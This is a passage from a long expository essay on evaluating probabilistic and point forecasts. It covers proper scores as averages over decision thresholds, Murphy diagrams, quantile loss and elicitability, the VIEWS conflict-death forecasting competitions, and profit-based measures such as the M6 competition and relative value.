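Dividing by uncertainty, as R² does, makes scores easier to compare across sets of questions, but in a mixed set it can give forecasters credit for knowing only the base rates. Suppose half the cases have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 1%, so the overall base rate is 25.5%. A forecaster who states 50% for every common case and 1% for every rare one has an R² of 0.32 against that overall rate, despite being unable to distinguish among the common cases or among the rare ones.

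Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative, which is often better than the overall average. Forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend, had a resolution of 0.079 °C relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 °C relative to an alternative that used the previous summer's temperature.

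### From costs to scores

Brier's colleague J. C. Thompson studied decisions while Brier worked on scores. Glahn (2004), a colleague of both, calls their papers of the early 1950s landmarks. Thompson wrote in 1952 about the shortcomings of forecasts without probabilities. Thompson and Brier's 1955 paper on the economic use of weather forecasts used the protect-or-not decision, which Richardson traces to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. In 1966 Murphy connected this decision to Brier's score by averaging a user's costs over all values of C/L between 0 and 1.

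The connection is more general than the protect-or-not decision. Take any user with any set of possible actions and a known cost for each combination of action and outcome. The user reads the forecast, works out the expected cost of each action as if the forecast were true, and takes the cheapest one. Now charge the forecaster whatever the user ends up paying. This charge is a proper score, for the following reason:

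- The forecaster believes that the probability is q. If they state q, the user takes the action that is cheapest on average when the probability is q.
- If they state something else, the user either takes the same action or switches to another.
- By the forecaster's own beliefs, no other action has a lower expected cost. The forecaster therefore cannot expect to gain by stating anything but q.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, state this result for any bounded cost function, along with its converse, that some cost function lies behind every proper score. The converse holds because the score is itself the cost function for a user whose only action is to write down a probability and who then pays the score as a fine. They conclude that anyone who picks a standard score also accepts the costs it implies, whether or not those costs suit the task.

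A score built from one user's costs is usually not strictly proper. A user with C = 2 and L = 100 does the same thing after a forecast of 3% as after a forecast of 90%, because both are above the user's threshold of C/L = 2%. Both forecasts therefore get the same score, and a forecaster who believes 3% can say 90% without penalty. To give forecasters a reason to be exact, a score has to combine users with different thresholds.

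### Every proper score is an average over decision thresholds

Consider a user with a loss of 1 and a protection cost of t, so the decision threshold is also t. Compared with someone who knows the outcome in advance, this user wastes t on a false alarm and loses an extra 1 − t on a miss. The user's avoidable cost is therefore

- t if the forecast was above t and the event did not happen,
- 1 − t if the forecast was t or lower and the event happened,
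- 0 otherwise.

For a yes-or-no event, every proper score is a weighted sum of these avoidable costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues credit this theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and to Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989).

For smooth scores the proof takes only a few steps. Write E(p) for the score after a forecast of p if the event happens and N(p) for the score if it does not. A forecaster who believes q expects qE(p) + (1 − q)N(p). If the score is proper, this has its minimum at p = q, so its slope there must be zero:

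qE′(q) + (1 − q)N′(q) = 0

Let h(q) stand for N′(q)/q. The equation then gives N′(q) = q h(q) and E′(q) = −(1 − q) h(q). Putting these back into the expected score, its slope at any other p is h(p)(p − q). This must not be negative when p is above q, so h can never be negative. If a perfect forecast scores 0, adding up the slopes gives

N(p) = ∫ t h(t) dt, from 0 to p

E(p) = ∫ (1 − t) h(t) dt, from p to 1

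If the event does not happen, users with thresholds below p protected needlessly, and each wasted t. If it happens, users with thresholds of p or above were unprotected, and each lost an extra 1 − t. The function h(t) is the score's weight on users with threshold t.

The formula h(p) = N′(p)/p gives the weights for any smooth proper score. For the Brier score, N(p) = p², so N′(p) = 2p and h(p) = 2 at every threshold. For the logarithmic score, N(p) = −ln(1 − p), so N′(p) = 1/(1 − p) and

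h(p) = 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)]

The economist and statistician Leonard Savage had described proper scores in a different way in 1971, with a curve that bends upwards. Draw such a curve, φ, over the range from 0 to 1, and draw the line that touches it at the stated probability p. The score is the vertical gap between the curve and the line at the outcome y, which is 0 or 1:

score = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p)

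With φ(t) = t², the gap is (y − p)², the squared error. The weight h(t) is the curve's second derivative, so thresholds count for more where the curve bends more sharply. If the curve is two straight lines that meet at a corner, the gap is the avoidable cost of a single user whose threshold is at that corner.

Because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, thresholds below 5% make up only 5% of its total weight. Thresholds up to 10%, which include the orchard owner's at 2% and the weather-warning user's at 10%, make up a tenth. Baranovski's result for R², which explained why forecaster B could save so much money with so small an R², reflects the same equal weighting.

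The logarithmic score gives far more weight than the Brier score to very low and very high thresholds. It gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much total weight as those between 10% and 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the higher range 44 times as much as the lower. The logarithmic score's penalty can be infinite because its weights grow like 1/t near zero, and the integral of 1/t down to 0 is infinite.

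In the example with 1,000 cases, Forecaster B gave a 0% probability to two events that happened, so B's logarithmic score is infinite even though the forecasts were useful. After recalibration, B's summed logarithmic score is 34.4, compared with 56.0 for the base rate. This is a 39% improvement over the base rate, compared with 15% on the Brier score.

### Two calibrated forecasters

As with the medical tests that Assel and colleagues compared, following the better-scoring of two calibrated forecasters can lead to greater losses. Suppose half of all cases have a base rate of 50%. Forecaster X splits these into two equal groups and correctly states 30% for one and 70% for the other, while forecaster Y states 50% for all of them. The other half have a base rate of 1%. X states 1% for all of these, while Y correctly states 5% for a fifth of them and 0% for the rest.

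For a calibrated forecast of p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). In the common cases X scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and Y scores 0.25, so X is ahead by 0.04. In the rare cases X scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Y scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in a fifth of the rare cases and 0 in the rest. Y's average is therefore 0.0095, which puts it ahead by 0.0004. X's advantage in the common cases is 100 times Y's in the rare ones.

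A user with C = 2 and L = 100 has a threshold of 2%, so this user protects in every common case, whether the forecast is 30%, 50% or 70%. X's extra information doesn't change the user's decisions in those cases. In the rare cases, X's forecast of 1% is below the threshold, so a user who follows X never protects and loses an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1 per case. A user who follows Y protects in a fifth of the rare cases, which costs an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per case, and never suffers an unprotected event. Following Y instead of X therefore saves this user an average of 0.6 per rare case.

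| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, common cases | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, rare cases | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| Brier score, all cases | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| R², all cases | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Logarithmic score, all cases | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Cost per common case | 2 | 2 |
| Cost per rare case | 1 | 0.4 |

A forecaster who stated 50% for common events and 1% for rare ones would get almost exactly the same R² as Y. Y's information about the rare cases saves the user more than half of the costs in those cases, but it raises R² by only 0.001.

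X still scores better than Y when each half is measured separately. X removes 16% of the uncertainty in the common cases (0.04 out of 0.25), and Y removes 4% in the rare ones (0.0004 out of 0.0099). X also scores better under the logarithmic score, although the ratio of X's advantage in the common cases to Y's in the rare cases falls from 100 to about 5 (0.082 to 0.016).

The reason is clear from the costs at different thresholds. With L fixed at 100, the differences are:

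| Decision threshold | Cheaper forecasts | Saving per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Y | 0.4 per rare case |
| 1% | Y | 0.8 per rare case |
| 2% | Y | 0.6 per rare case |
| 4% | Y | 0.2 per rare case |
| 5% to 30% | No difference | 0 |
| 40% | X | 5 per common case |
| 50% | X | 10 per common case |
| 60% | X | 5 per common case |
| 70% or more | No difference | 0 |

Y is better at every threshold below 5%, and X is better at every threshold between 30% and 70%. X's range is eight times as wide, and the savings there are larger because protection costs more. A forecasting service whose users all had the same L and thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 should prefer X, and the Brier score would correctly measure how much those users gained. A service for orchard owners and road crews, most of whom have thresholds of a few percent, should prefer Y.

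DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes "refinement", which ranks one calibrated forecaster above another only when the first is at least as informative for every purpose. This partial ranking leaves many pairs of forecasters, including X and Y, unranked. Any single score ranks the two, but the order depends on the weights in the score as well as on the forecasts.

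### Plotting every threshold separately

Ehm and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the average avoidable cost at each threshold instead of summing it across thresholds. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Murphy's work on similar displays in the 1970s. The horizontal axis is the threshold, and each forecaster has one curve, with lower values better. The area under a curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. Y's curve would be lower than X's on the far left and higher in the middle, and the two would coincide elsewhere.

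If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score, because every proper score is a weighted sum of points on the curve, with no negative weights. Ehm and colleagues say that such a forecaster "dominates" the other. Any cost function also yields a proper score, so the conclusion covers users with more than two options, such as a farmer who can cover all, some or none of the crop. All of these users would pay no more on average by following the dominant forecaster, whatever their costs.

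To check whether one forecaster dominates another on a finite set of forecasts, it is enough to compare their curves at each probability that either has stated and just below it. This works because the difference between the curves is made up of straight segments and can only jump or change slope at those probabilities.

Ehm and colleagues tried this on artificial data for ten forecasters and 21 yes-or-no events, designed to resemble a public forecasting project on world affairs. They found dominance in three of the 45 pairs. Forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10. Forecaster 3 also had the lowest cost over a wide range of thresholds, so most scores would probably put this forecaster near the top. But forecaster 9 was the best for thresholds between 2% and 4%. A user with C = 2 and L = 100 who chose the forecaster that did best over most of the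 range would have chosen the wrong one. With only 21 events, though, the order at any one threshold could easily be luck.

Their study of US recessions used 186 quarters of real forecasts and found clearer results. It compared probabilities from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters with those from a statistical model that used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the current quarter, the survey had a lower average loss than the model at every threshold. The 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds, so the model may have been just as good at higher ones. The professionals had the advantage of seeing economic news from within the quarter. The model compared better when both forecast further ahead.

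Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert (2014) that one forecaster dominates another if both make ideal use of their information and the first has all of the second's information and more. In the example, a third forecaster who had both X's information about the common cases and Y's about the rare ones would dominate both of them. Real forecasters seldom meet these conditions, because they usually have different information and their probabilities are usually somewhat miscalibrated.

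Miscalibration alone can make two curves cross. Forecaster B's original curve crosses that of the base rate, but after recalibration B dominates the base rate. A Murphy diagram of the original forecasts shows how they perform for users who take the stated probabilities at face value, so it may understate their value to someone who knows how to correct them.

Ehm and colleagues also prove similar theorems for forecasts of a numerical outcome's mean or quantile, with the horizontal axis showing levels of the outcome instead of probabilities. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends the approach to expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst few percent of cases. For probability forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, such as rain, snow or neither, Ehm and colleagues cite mathematical results that appear to rule out a comparably simple set of curves.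 The test that one forecaster is better at every threshold, and therefore better for every user, works in full only for yes-or-no events.

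## 1969 to 2011: unequal costs of error and the choice of a point forecast

Many decisions are about a quantity, such as how many hospital beds to keep free or how much food aid to send. The forecast for such a decision is often a single number, called a point forecast. Forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high usually do different amounts of harm. For example, a missing hospital bed does more harm than an empty one.

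Forecasting theorists long assumed that the cost of an error is proportional to its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low. Under that assumption, the best single forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. The economist Clive Granger, in a 1969 paper reprinted in *Essays in Econometrics* (2001), wrote that the assumption was "not particularly realistic" in economics and management. When errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, the best forecast generally lies to one side of the mean. Granger suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast to allow for this, and described the method as useful but not optimal.

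### The stock-ordering rule

Suppose a shop has to decide how many units of a product to order. Each unit short costs u and each unit over costs o. If the shop raises its order from x to x + 1, the extra unit saves u when demand exceeds x and wastes o when it does not. The expected gain is

u × P(demand > x) − o × P(demand ≤ x)

The shop should keep raising the order as long as this gain is positive. It therefore stops at the smallest x for which

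P(demand ≤ x) ≥ u/(u + o)

This x is a quantile of demand. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the amount that demand stays at or below with probability 0.9. The best order is the u/(u + o) quantile, which is the median when shortages and surpluses cost the same.

The rule amounts to a protect-or-not decision for each unit, with C = o and L = u + o. The shop should stock a unit if the chance of needing it is greater than o/(u + o).

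The matching score is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a quantile level α, it is

- α(y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast,
- (1 − α)(x − y) otherwise.

When α = u/(u + o), this score equals the shop's cost divided by u + o, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the shop's costs do. Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) traces the result to a 1961 textbook on decision theory.

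### An example with tiles

*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) mentions bathroom tiles, which a hardware store does not sell on most days, until a customer redoing a bathroom buys many. Suppose the store sells no tiles with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. Each tile the store is short costs it 30, and each tile left over costs it 1.

For a forecast x between 0 and 100, the expected absolute error is 0.95x + 0.05(100 − x), or 5 + 0.9x, which is lowest at x = 0. The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 5. The store's expected cost is

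0.95x + 30 × 0.05 × (100 − x) = 150 − 0.55x

which is lowest at x = 100.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 475 | 147.25 |
| 100 | 95 | 9,500 | 95 |

The ordering rule gives the same answer. The level u/(u + o) is 30/31, or 0.968, and the probability of selling no tiles is only 0.95, so the quantile at that level is 100. Forecasting 100 every day gives an R² of about −19, yet acting on that forecast costs the store the least. Ordering the mean, five tiles, is hardly better than ordering none, because five tiles are of little use to a customer who needs 100.

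The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with ordinary groceries. Tichy and colleagues use the Poisson distribution as a first approximation for grocery sales, since many customers each have a small chance of buying a given item. A product that sells 0.5 units a day on average then sells nothing on 61% of days, so a forecast of 0 has the smallest expected absolute error. With the same costs of 30 and 1, the shop should stock two units, for an expected cost of about 2 per day, compared with 15 for stocking none.

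### Other unequal costs

The ordering rule assumes that every missing unit costs the same. Another option is the linex loss, which Hal Varian proposed in 1975 for property assessment. If d is the outcome minus the forecast, the loss is

exp(ad) − ad − 1

With a positive a, the loss grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and almost linearly when it is too high. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives a best forecast of ln(E[exp(aY)]) ÷ a, where Y is the outcome. For the tiles, this is about 42 if a = 0.05 and 70 if a = 0.1. A third option is to use the squared error, multiplied by 30 when the forecast is too low, which gives a best forecast of 61. The forecaster therefore needs to know how fast the loss grows with the size of the error, as well as that shortages are worse than surpluses.

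Even these losses depend only on the error. The encyclopedia entry *Loss Functions* (2008) covers costs that change over time or with the outcome itself.

Granger's added constant works well if the spread of possible outcomes stays about the same. Suppose demand follows a normal distribution and each unit of shortage costs 30 times as much as each unit of surplus. The best order is then the mean plus 1.85 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 in a quiet month and 40 in a busy one, the best order is 18.5 above the mean in the quiet month and 74 above it in the busy one, so no single constant suits both.

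Granger also proved that no added constant is necessary when costs are symmetric, under conditions that Gneiting restates. One condition is that the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, which is not true in the tile example. Absolute error penalizes errors in both directions equally, but the best forecast under it in that example is 0, while the mean is 5. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. Finding the best forecast generally requires applying the user's cost function to the whole distribution.

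### Functionals, consistency and elicitability

The same beliefs about tile sales give a median of 0, a mean of 5 and a 0.968 quantile of 100. The median, the mean and the quantile are each a functional, which is a rule that turns a probability distribution into a number. Someone who asks for "a forecast" without naming a functional may receive any of the three numbers.

Gneiting sets out how scores and functionals fit together:

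- A score is consistent for a functional if reporting that functional gives the lowest expected score, whatever the distribution.
- It is strictly consistent if every other number has a higher expected score.
- A functional is elicitable if some score is strictly consistent for it.

A score for single-number forecasts is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if reporting that quantity gives the forecaster the best expected score, just as a proper score for probability forecasts is one where reporting the probabilities the forecaster believes does so. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and quantile loss for the chosen quantile.

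Each of these functionals has many consistent scores. For the mean, under some technical conditions, they are the scores that Savage's curve formula produces, now with any number allowed as the outcome. For a quantile, one can apply the same increasing function, such as a logarithm, to both the forecast and the outcome before computing the quantile loss, without changing the best forecast.

Taking logarithms changes the best forecast under squared error. If the store scores its tile forecasts by the squared difference between ln(x + 1) and ln(y + 1), where adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero, the best forecast drops from 5 to 0.26.

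Some functionals, such as the variance, are not elicitable. If sales are certain to be 0, or certain to be 100, the variance is 0, so a strictly consistent score for the variance would make 0 the best report in both cases. The expected score under a 50:50 mixture of these cases is the average of their expected scores, so 0 would be the best report there too. But the variance of the mixture is 2,500, so no such score can exist. Gneiting shows that the average of the worst few percent of losses, a popular measure of financial risk, is not elicitable either.

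### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value to show what happens when the score and the functional do not match. Each day's value was the square of a normally distributed number with mean 0. The variance of that number rose after large movements and otherwise drifted back towards a long-run average of 1.

The "statistician" knew the process and each day's variance, and always forecast the true mean. The "optimist" forecast 5 every day and the "pessimist" 0.05. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knew what the statistician knew, was also told in advance which score would be used, and gave the best forecast for that score. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. Lower values are better for all the scores.

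| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a ratio) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beat the statistician on relative error, although neither used any information about the day. Mr. Bayes tied with the statistician on squared error and did best on every other score.

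The statistician lost because the mean was the wrong number to report. The values were highly skewed, with a median only 0.455 times the mean. Multiplying every forecast by 0.455 would have lowered the statistician's absolute error from 0.97 to 0.86 without any new information about the asset. For relative error, the right multiplier was 2.366.

Percentage error has no useful best forecast in this simulation. Mr. Bayes forecast 0.0000000001 every day and was therefore wrong by almost exactly 100%. As Tichy and colleagues point out, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but there is no limit for one that is too high. Percentage error thus favours low forecasts, which is dangerous when shortages cost more than surpluses. Gneiting cites a 2007 survey of organizations in which 44% of respondents used percentage error.

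### Announcing the score or naming the functional

Gneiting recommends one of two remedies. The evaluator can announce the score in advance, so forecasters can work out the best number to report. Or the evaluator can ask for a particular functional, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile, and use a score consistent for it.

Announcing the score works well when there is one user with known costs, because the score can be that user's cost. The store would announce quantile loss at level 0.968, and a forecaster who believed the probabilities in the example would forecast 100. Naming the functional instead makes the forecast easier for other people to interpret, but the evaluator must still choose among the scores consistent with that functional, which can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

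Many organizations report several error measures. Gneiting accepts this if all of them are consistent for the same functional. If a competition uses both squared and absolute error, entrants should be allowed to submit a separate number for each. Otherwise they have to guess which score matters more, or submit a compromise that is best for neither.

Neither remedy makes scores comparable between products. Tichy and colleagues say that an average absolute error of about 70% of sales can be excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. Random variation in purchases is larger relative to sales when sales are low. A manager who compared the two percentages would spend time on the wrong forecast.

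Gneiting prefers to ask for the whole distribution, from which each user can take the functional that fits their loss function. The organizers of a series of conflict-forecasting competitions first asked for point forecasts and eventually switched to whole distributions.

### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Deaths in armed conflict resemble the tile sales, being zero in most places and months and occasionally very high. For the first competition of the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022), in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, received forecasts from 15 teams. The teams had to predict the change in monthly deaths across Africa, two to seven months ahead. The organizers measured it as

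ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last known month + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 0 to 10 deaths counts the same as a rise from 10 to 120.

The organizers had announced squared error as a score, but they also wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction of change right, so they introduced TADDA, short for "targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation". It adds a penalty to the absolute error when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −0.048 to 0.048, a change of about 5%. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. If the outcome is −0.3, a forecast of 0.5 has an absolute error of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.452, for a total of 1.252. A forecast of no change scores 0.3 for the same outcome and can never incur the penalty.

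At the country level, no submitted model beat the no-change forecast on TADDA. The scoring committee did not want to favour models that predict almost no change, so it ranked the entries on squared error instead.

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, worked out which number a forecaster should report under TADDA. For a possible increase, the rule is as follows (decreases mirror it):

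- If neither an increase beyond the band nor a decrease beyond it has a probability above 50%, the forecaster should report the median, which lies inside the band.
- If an increase is only a little more likely than not, the forecaster should report the edge of the band, 0.048.
- If the probability of an increase is above (1 + q)/2, where q is the probability of a decrease beyond the band, the forecaster should report the quantile at level (1 − q)/2. This is usually below the median.

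They illustrate the effect with a skewed distribution that has a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. The best report under TADDA is about 0.06, even though the forecaster sees a 62% chance of an increase beyond the band. Reporting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, and reporting zero gives 0.216. A forecaster who knows the true distribution and reports its mean can therefore do worse than someone who always forecasts no change. Most of the teams had built their models to minimize squared error, so they were in much the same position as Gneiting's statistician.

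Bracher and colleagues then tested this explanation on data for African countries from 2017 to 2019. They made a simple probability forecast by treating each of the last nine monthly death counts as equally likely to recur. From this distribution they took two point forecasts, the mean and the number expected to score best on TADDA. They compared these with the no-change forecast and the VIEWS ensemble, which combined several models. The scores are averages over the six lead times.

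| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Nine-month forecast, mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Nine-month forecast, best number for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The two nine-month forecasts use the same information, but only one beats the no-change forecast on TADDA. The result also depends on the size of the mismatch. When Bracher and colleagues used three to seven months of data instead of nine, even the mean did slightly better than no change on TADDA.

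The no-change forecast was hard to beat partly because 72% of the actual changes were zero. But TADDA also gave forecasters a reason to stay close to zero even when they expected a change. Bracher and colleagues doubt that anyone needs the functional TADDA rewards. They suggest scoring the size of the change with squared or absolute error, scoring the stated probability of an increase separately with the Brier score, and collecting full probability distributions.

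### From single numbers to distributions

Entrants in the next VIEWS competition had to submit distributions, as up to 1,000 simulated death counts for each place and month. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* explains that 87% of monthly country totals and 99% of monthly grid-cell totals are zero, so the mean is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. A forecast with a 1% chance of 120 deaths has a mean of 1.2, and so does one with a 60% chance of two deaths, but a relief agency would prepare very differently for the two. (The article's own example has one death instead of two, which gives a mean of 0.6.)

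The organizers also stopped taking logarithms of the death counts, partly to reward models that forecast above zero. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every possible death count x, the CRPS compares the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer with 1 if the actual count was x or lower, and with 0 if it was higher. It then adds up the squared differences.

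When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The all-zero forecast for grid cells in 2018 therefore scored 0.144 on both. The main model in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* scored slightly worse than the all-zero forecast on absolute error but better on the CRPS, with 0.130. The model seldom put most of its probability on violence, even in cells where violence was fairly likely. Its distributions still distinguished dangerous cells from quiet ones, but this did little to improve its absolute error.

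The model's average CRPS was about 10% lower than the all-zero forecast's in 2018, but less than 2% lower in 2021 (0.925 against 0.940). Most of both 2021 averages came from a few very high death tolls that neither forecast had anticipated.

A zero forecast can still do well on the CRPS. In the competition, it beat the benchmark built from each cell's previous twelve months on that score. The twelve-month benchmark did better on a second score, a version of the logarithmic score that groups death counts into ranges, with 0.09 against 0.11 for the zero forecast (lower is better). For whole countries, the benchmark was better on both scores, with a CRPS of 49.4 against 56.8.

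The elaborate models did not win when forecasters submitted distributions either. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), as of February 2025 a benchmark based on recent history led both the country and grid rankings for the months since July 2024. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) also warns that common error measures can favour cautious forecasts when most values are zero.

The CRPS also equals twice the quantile loss averaged evenly over all levels from 0 to 1. If each unit of aid short costs an agency 30 times as much as each unit over, the agency needs the quantile at level 0.968. Only about 3% of the range lies at or above that level. The CRPS is therefore a reasonable summary for a group of users whose cost ratios vary widely, but it may rank forecasts badly for this agency.

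### When users do not know their costs

The ordering rule requires a cost ratio, and few users could say whether a shortage costs them 10 or 50 times as much as a surplus. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) developed a method for inferring the ratio from past forecasts.

In the simplest version, each unit of error costs u if the forecast is too low and o if it is too high. A forecaster who minimizes expected cost reports the quantile at level u/(u + o), so over many cases the outcome should fall below the forecast in about that share of them. If the outcome is below the forecast in 80 of 100 cases, the forecaster has behaved as if u/(u + o) were 0.8, and so as if each unit too low cost four times as much as each unit too high. If u and o multiply the squared error instead, the estimate of u/(u + o) is the share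 of the total absolute error that comes from forecasts that were too high.

Unequal costs could explain any bias, so the method includes a test. If costs are stable and the forecaster uses information well, the share of outcomes below the forecast should not depend on anything known when the forecast was made. If outcomes fell below the forecast 95% of the time after a good year and 60% after a bad one, no single cost ratio would account for both figures. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann applied the method to International Monetary Fund and OECD forecasts of government budget deficits. They found that allowing for unequal costs could change the conclusion about whether the forecasts were rational.

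The inferred ratio describes the forecaster's behavior, which may not match the user's needs. A forecaster who fears public criticism for false alarms may forecast too low even if shortages are far more harmful. Scoring future forecasts with that ratio would reward the same mistake.

The method also reveals less about rare events. In the tile example, the best forecast is 0 if the cost ratio is below 19 to 1 and 100 if it is above. If a forecaster gave 0 for years, we would learn only that they acted as if the ratio were no higher than 19. But the store doesn't need a precise ratio to choose its order. If its manager is confident that a missing tile costs at least 20 times as much as a spare one, the best order is 100.

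## 1991 onward: measuring forecasts by profit, cost saved and clinical benefit

Another way to judge forecasts is to measure the profit from acting on them. Economists had a particular reason to try this, because firms pay for professional forecasts even though a naive model often does about as well on the usual error measures. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, suggested that errors may be a poor guide to profit. They calculated the profits from trading on forecasts of US Treasury bill rates and compared them with the forecasts' errors.

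Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, explain that profit had no significant correlation with root mean squared error, and that the correlation was often positive, with larger errors going with larger profits. Profit did rise with directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of the change right.

For example, suppose a price always rises or falls by 1, equally often. A forecaster predicts +3 before every rise and −3 before every fall. Each squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a forecast of no change, so the forecaster's R² is −3. But a trader who buys before each forecast rise and sells before each forecast fall makes 1 every time, while a trader who follows the no-change forecast makes nothing.

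Even a calibrated forecaster can have a tiny R² and still be useful to a trader. If forecasts and price changes follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero, then

directional accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²)/π

*A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (2026) notes that financial models that score poorly on the size of changes can still predict their direction. An R² of 0.01 corresponds to 53.2% directional accuracy, which may be enough to make money if trading costs are low.

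Directional accuracy counts every move equally, so it can mislead when a few large moves matter most. Suppose a price moves by 1 on nine days and by 20 on the tenth. A trader who is right on the nine small moves and wrong on the large one has 90% accuracy but loses 11, while a trader who is right only on the large move has 10% accuracy but gains 11.

Dorfman and McIntosh allowed for this by simulating trades on real prices for corn and soybean futures. They made artificial forecasts that were right a chosen percentage of the time, spread the correct ones at random over 250 trading days, and repeated this 5,000 times for each level of accuracy. They worked out the guaranteed sum that a trader would value as highly as the uncertain profit. For a trader with little aversion to risk, forecasts with 55% accuracy in 1988 were worth about $6,400 a year on one soybean contract. Equally accurate forecasts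 were worth −$1,700 on one corn contract, because the gains did not cover the costs of trading.

### Forecasts and investments in the M6 competition

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger comparison, which ran for a year from March 2022. Every four weeks, teams submitted forecasts and investments for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, they gave the probabilities that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the next fifth, and so on. They also stated what share of their budget they would bet on its price rising or falling.

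The organizers scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered categories. Lower scores are better, and giving each fifth a probability of 20% scores 0.16. They scored the investments by dividing the return by its standard deviation, which rewarded teams for earning high returns relative to their risk.

Only 38 of the 163 teams that competed for the whole year beat the trivial 20% forecast. The investments of 47 teams beat a portfolio spread equally over all 100 assets, and 11 teams beat both benchmarks. Among the 138 teams that submitted something other than the trivial forecast, forecast and investment scores had a correlation of only 0.04.

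This is weaker evidence against the value of accuracy than it looks, because the teams did not have to invest according to their forecasts, and many apparently didn't. Even the 15 best investors put no more money into the assets they forecast well than into the others. The top forecasts also differed little in quality, since no team that beat both benchmarks improved on the trivial forecast's score by more than 2.2%. One year of returns depends heavily on luck, and 39 teams submitted only once and kept the same forecasts and investments for all twelve periods. Good forecasters in M6 were not generally good investors that year, but this leaves open what a user would have gained by following better forecasts.

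### Relative value

Profit in a market depends on the trader's rules and stakes, so it is hard to compare across studies. Meteorologists returned to the protect-or-not decision and found a more standard measure. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* notes that meteorologists continued to use decision theory to evaluate forecasts, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

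In 2000 David Richardson used this measure, called relative value, to assess ensemble forecasts. To make an ensemble forecast, a weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and takes the share of runs that produce an event as the event's probability. Relative value compares three costs:

relative value = (cost without the forecast − cost with the forecast) ÷ (cost without the forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

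Relative value is the saving from a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one. Both are measured against what the user would do without a forecast, which is to always protect or never protect, whichever is cheaper. A value of 1 means the forecast saves as much as a perfect one, 0 means it saves nothing, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it. Forecaster B cut the first user's costs from 1,000 to 280, and a perfect forecast would have cut them to 20, so its relative value is 720/980, or 0.73.

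Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. Consider first a user whose threshold C/L is above the base rate of 1.8%, so that never protecting is the cheaper default. Each hit saves L − C and each false alarm wastes C. A perfect forecaster would have caught all 51 tornadoes, so

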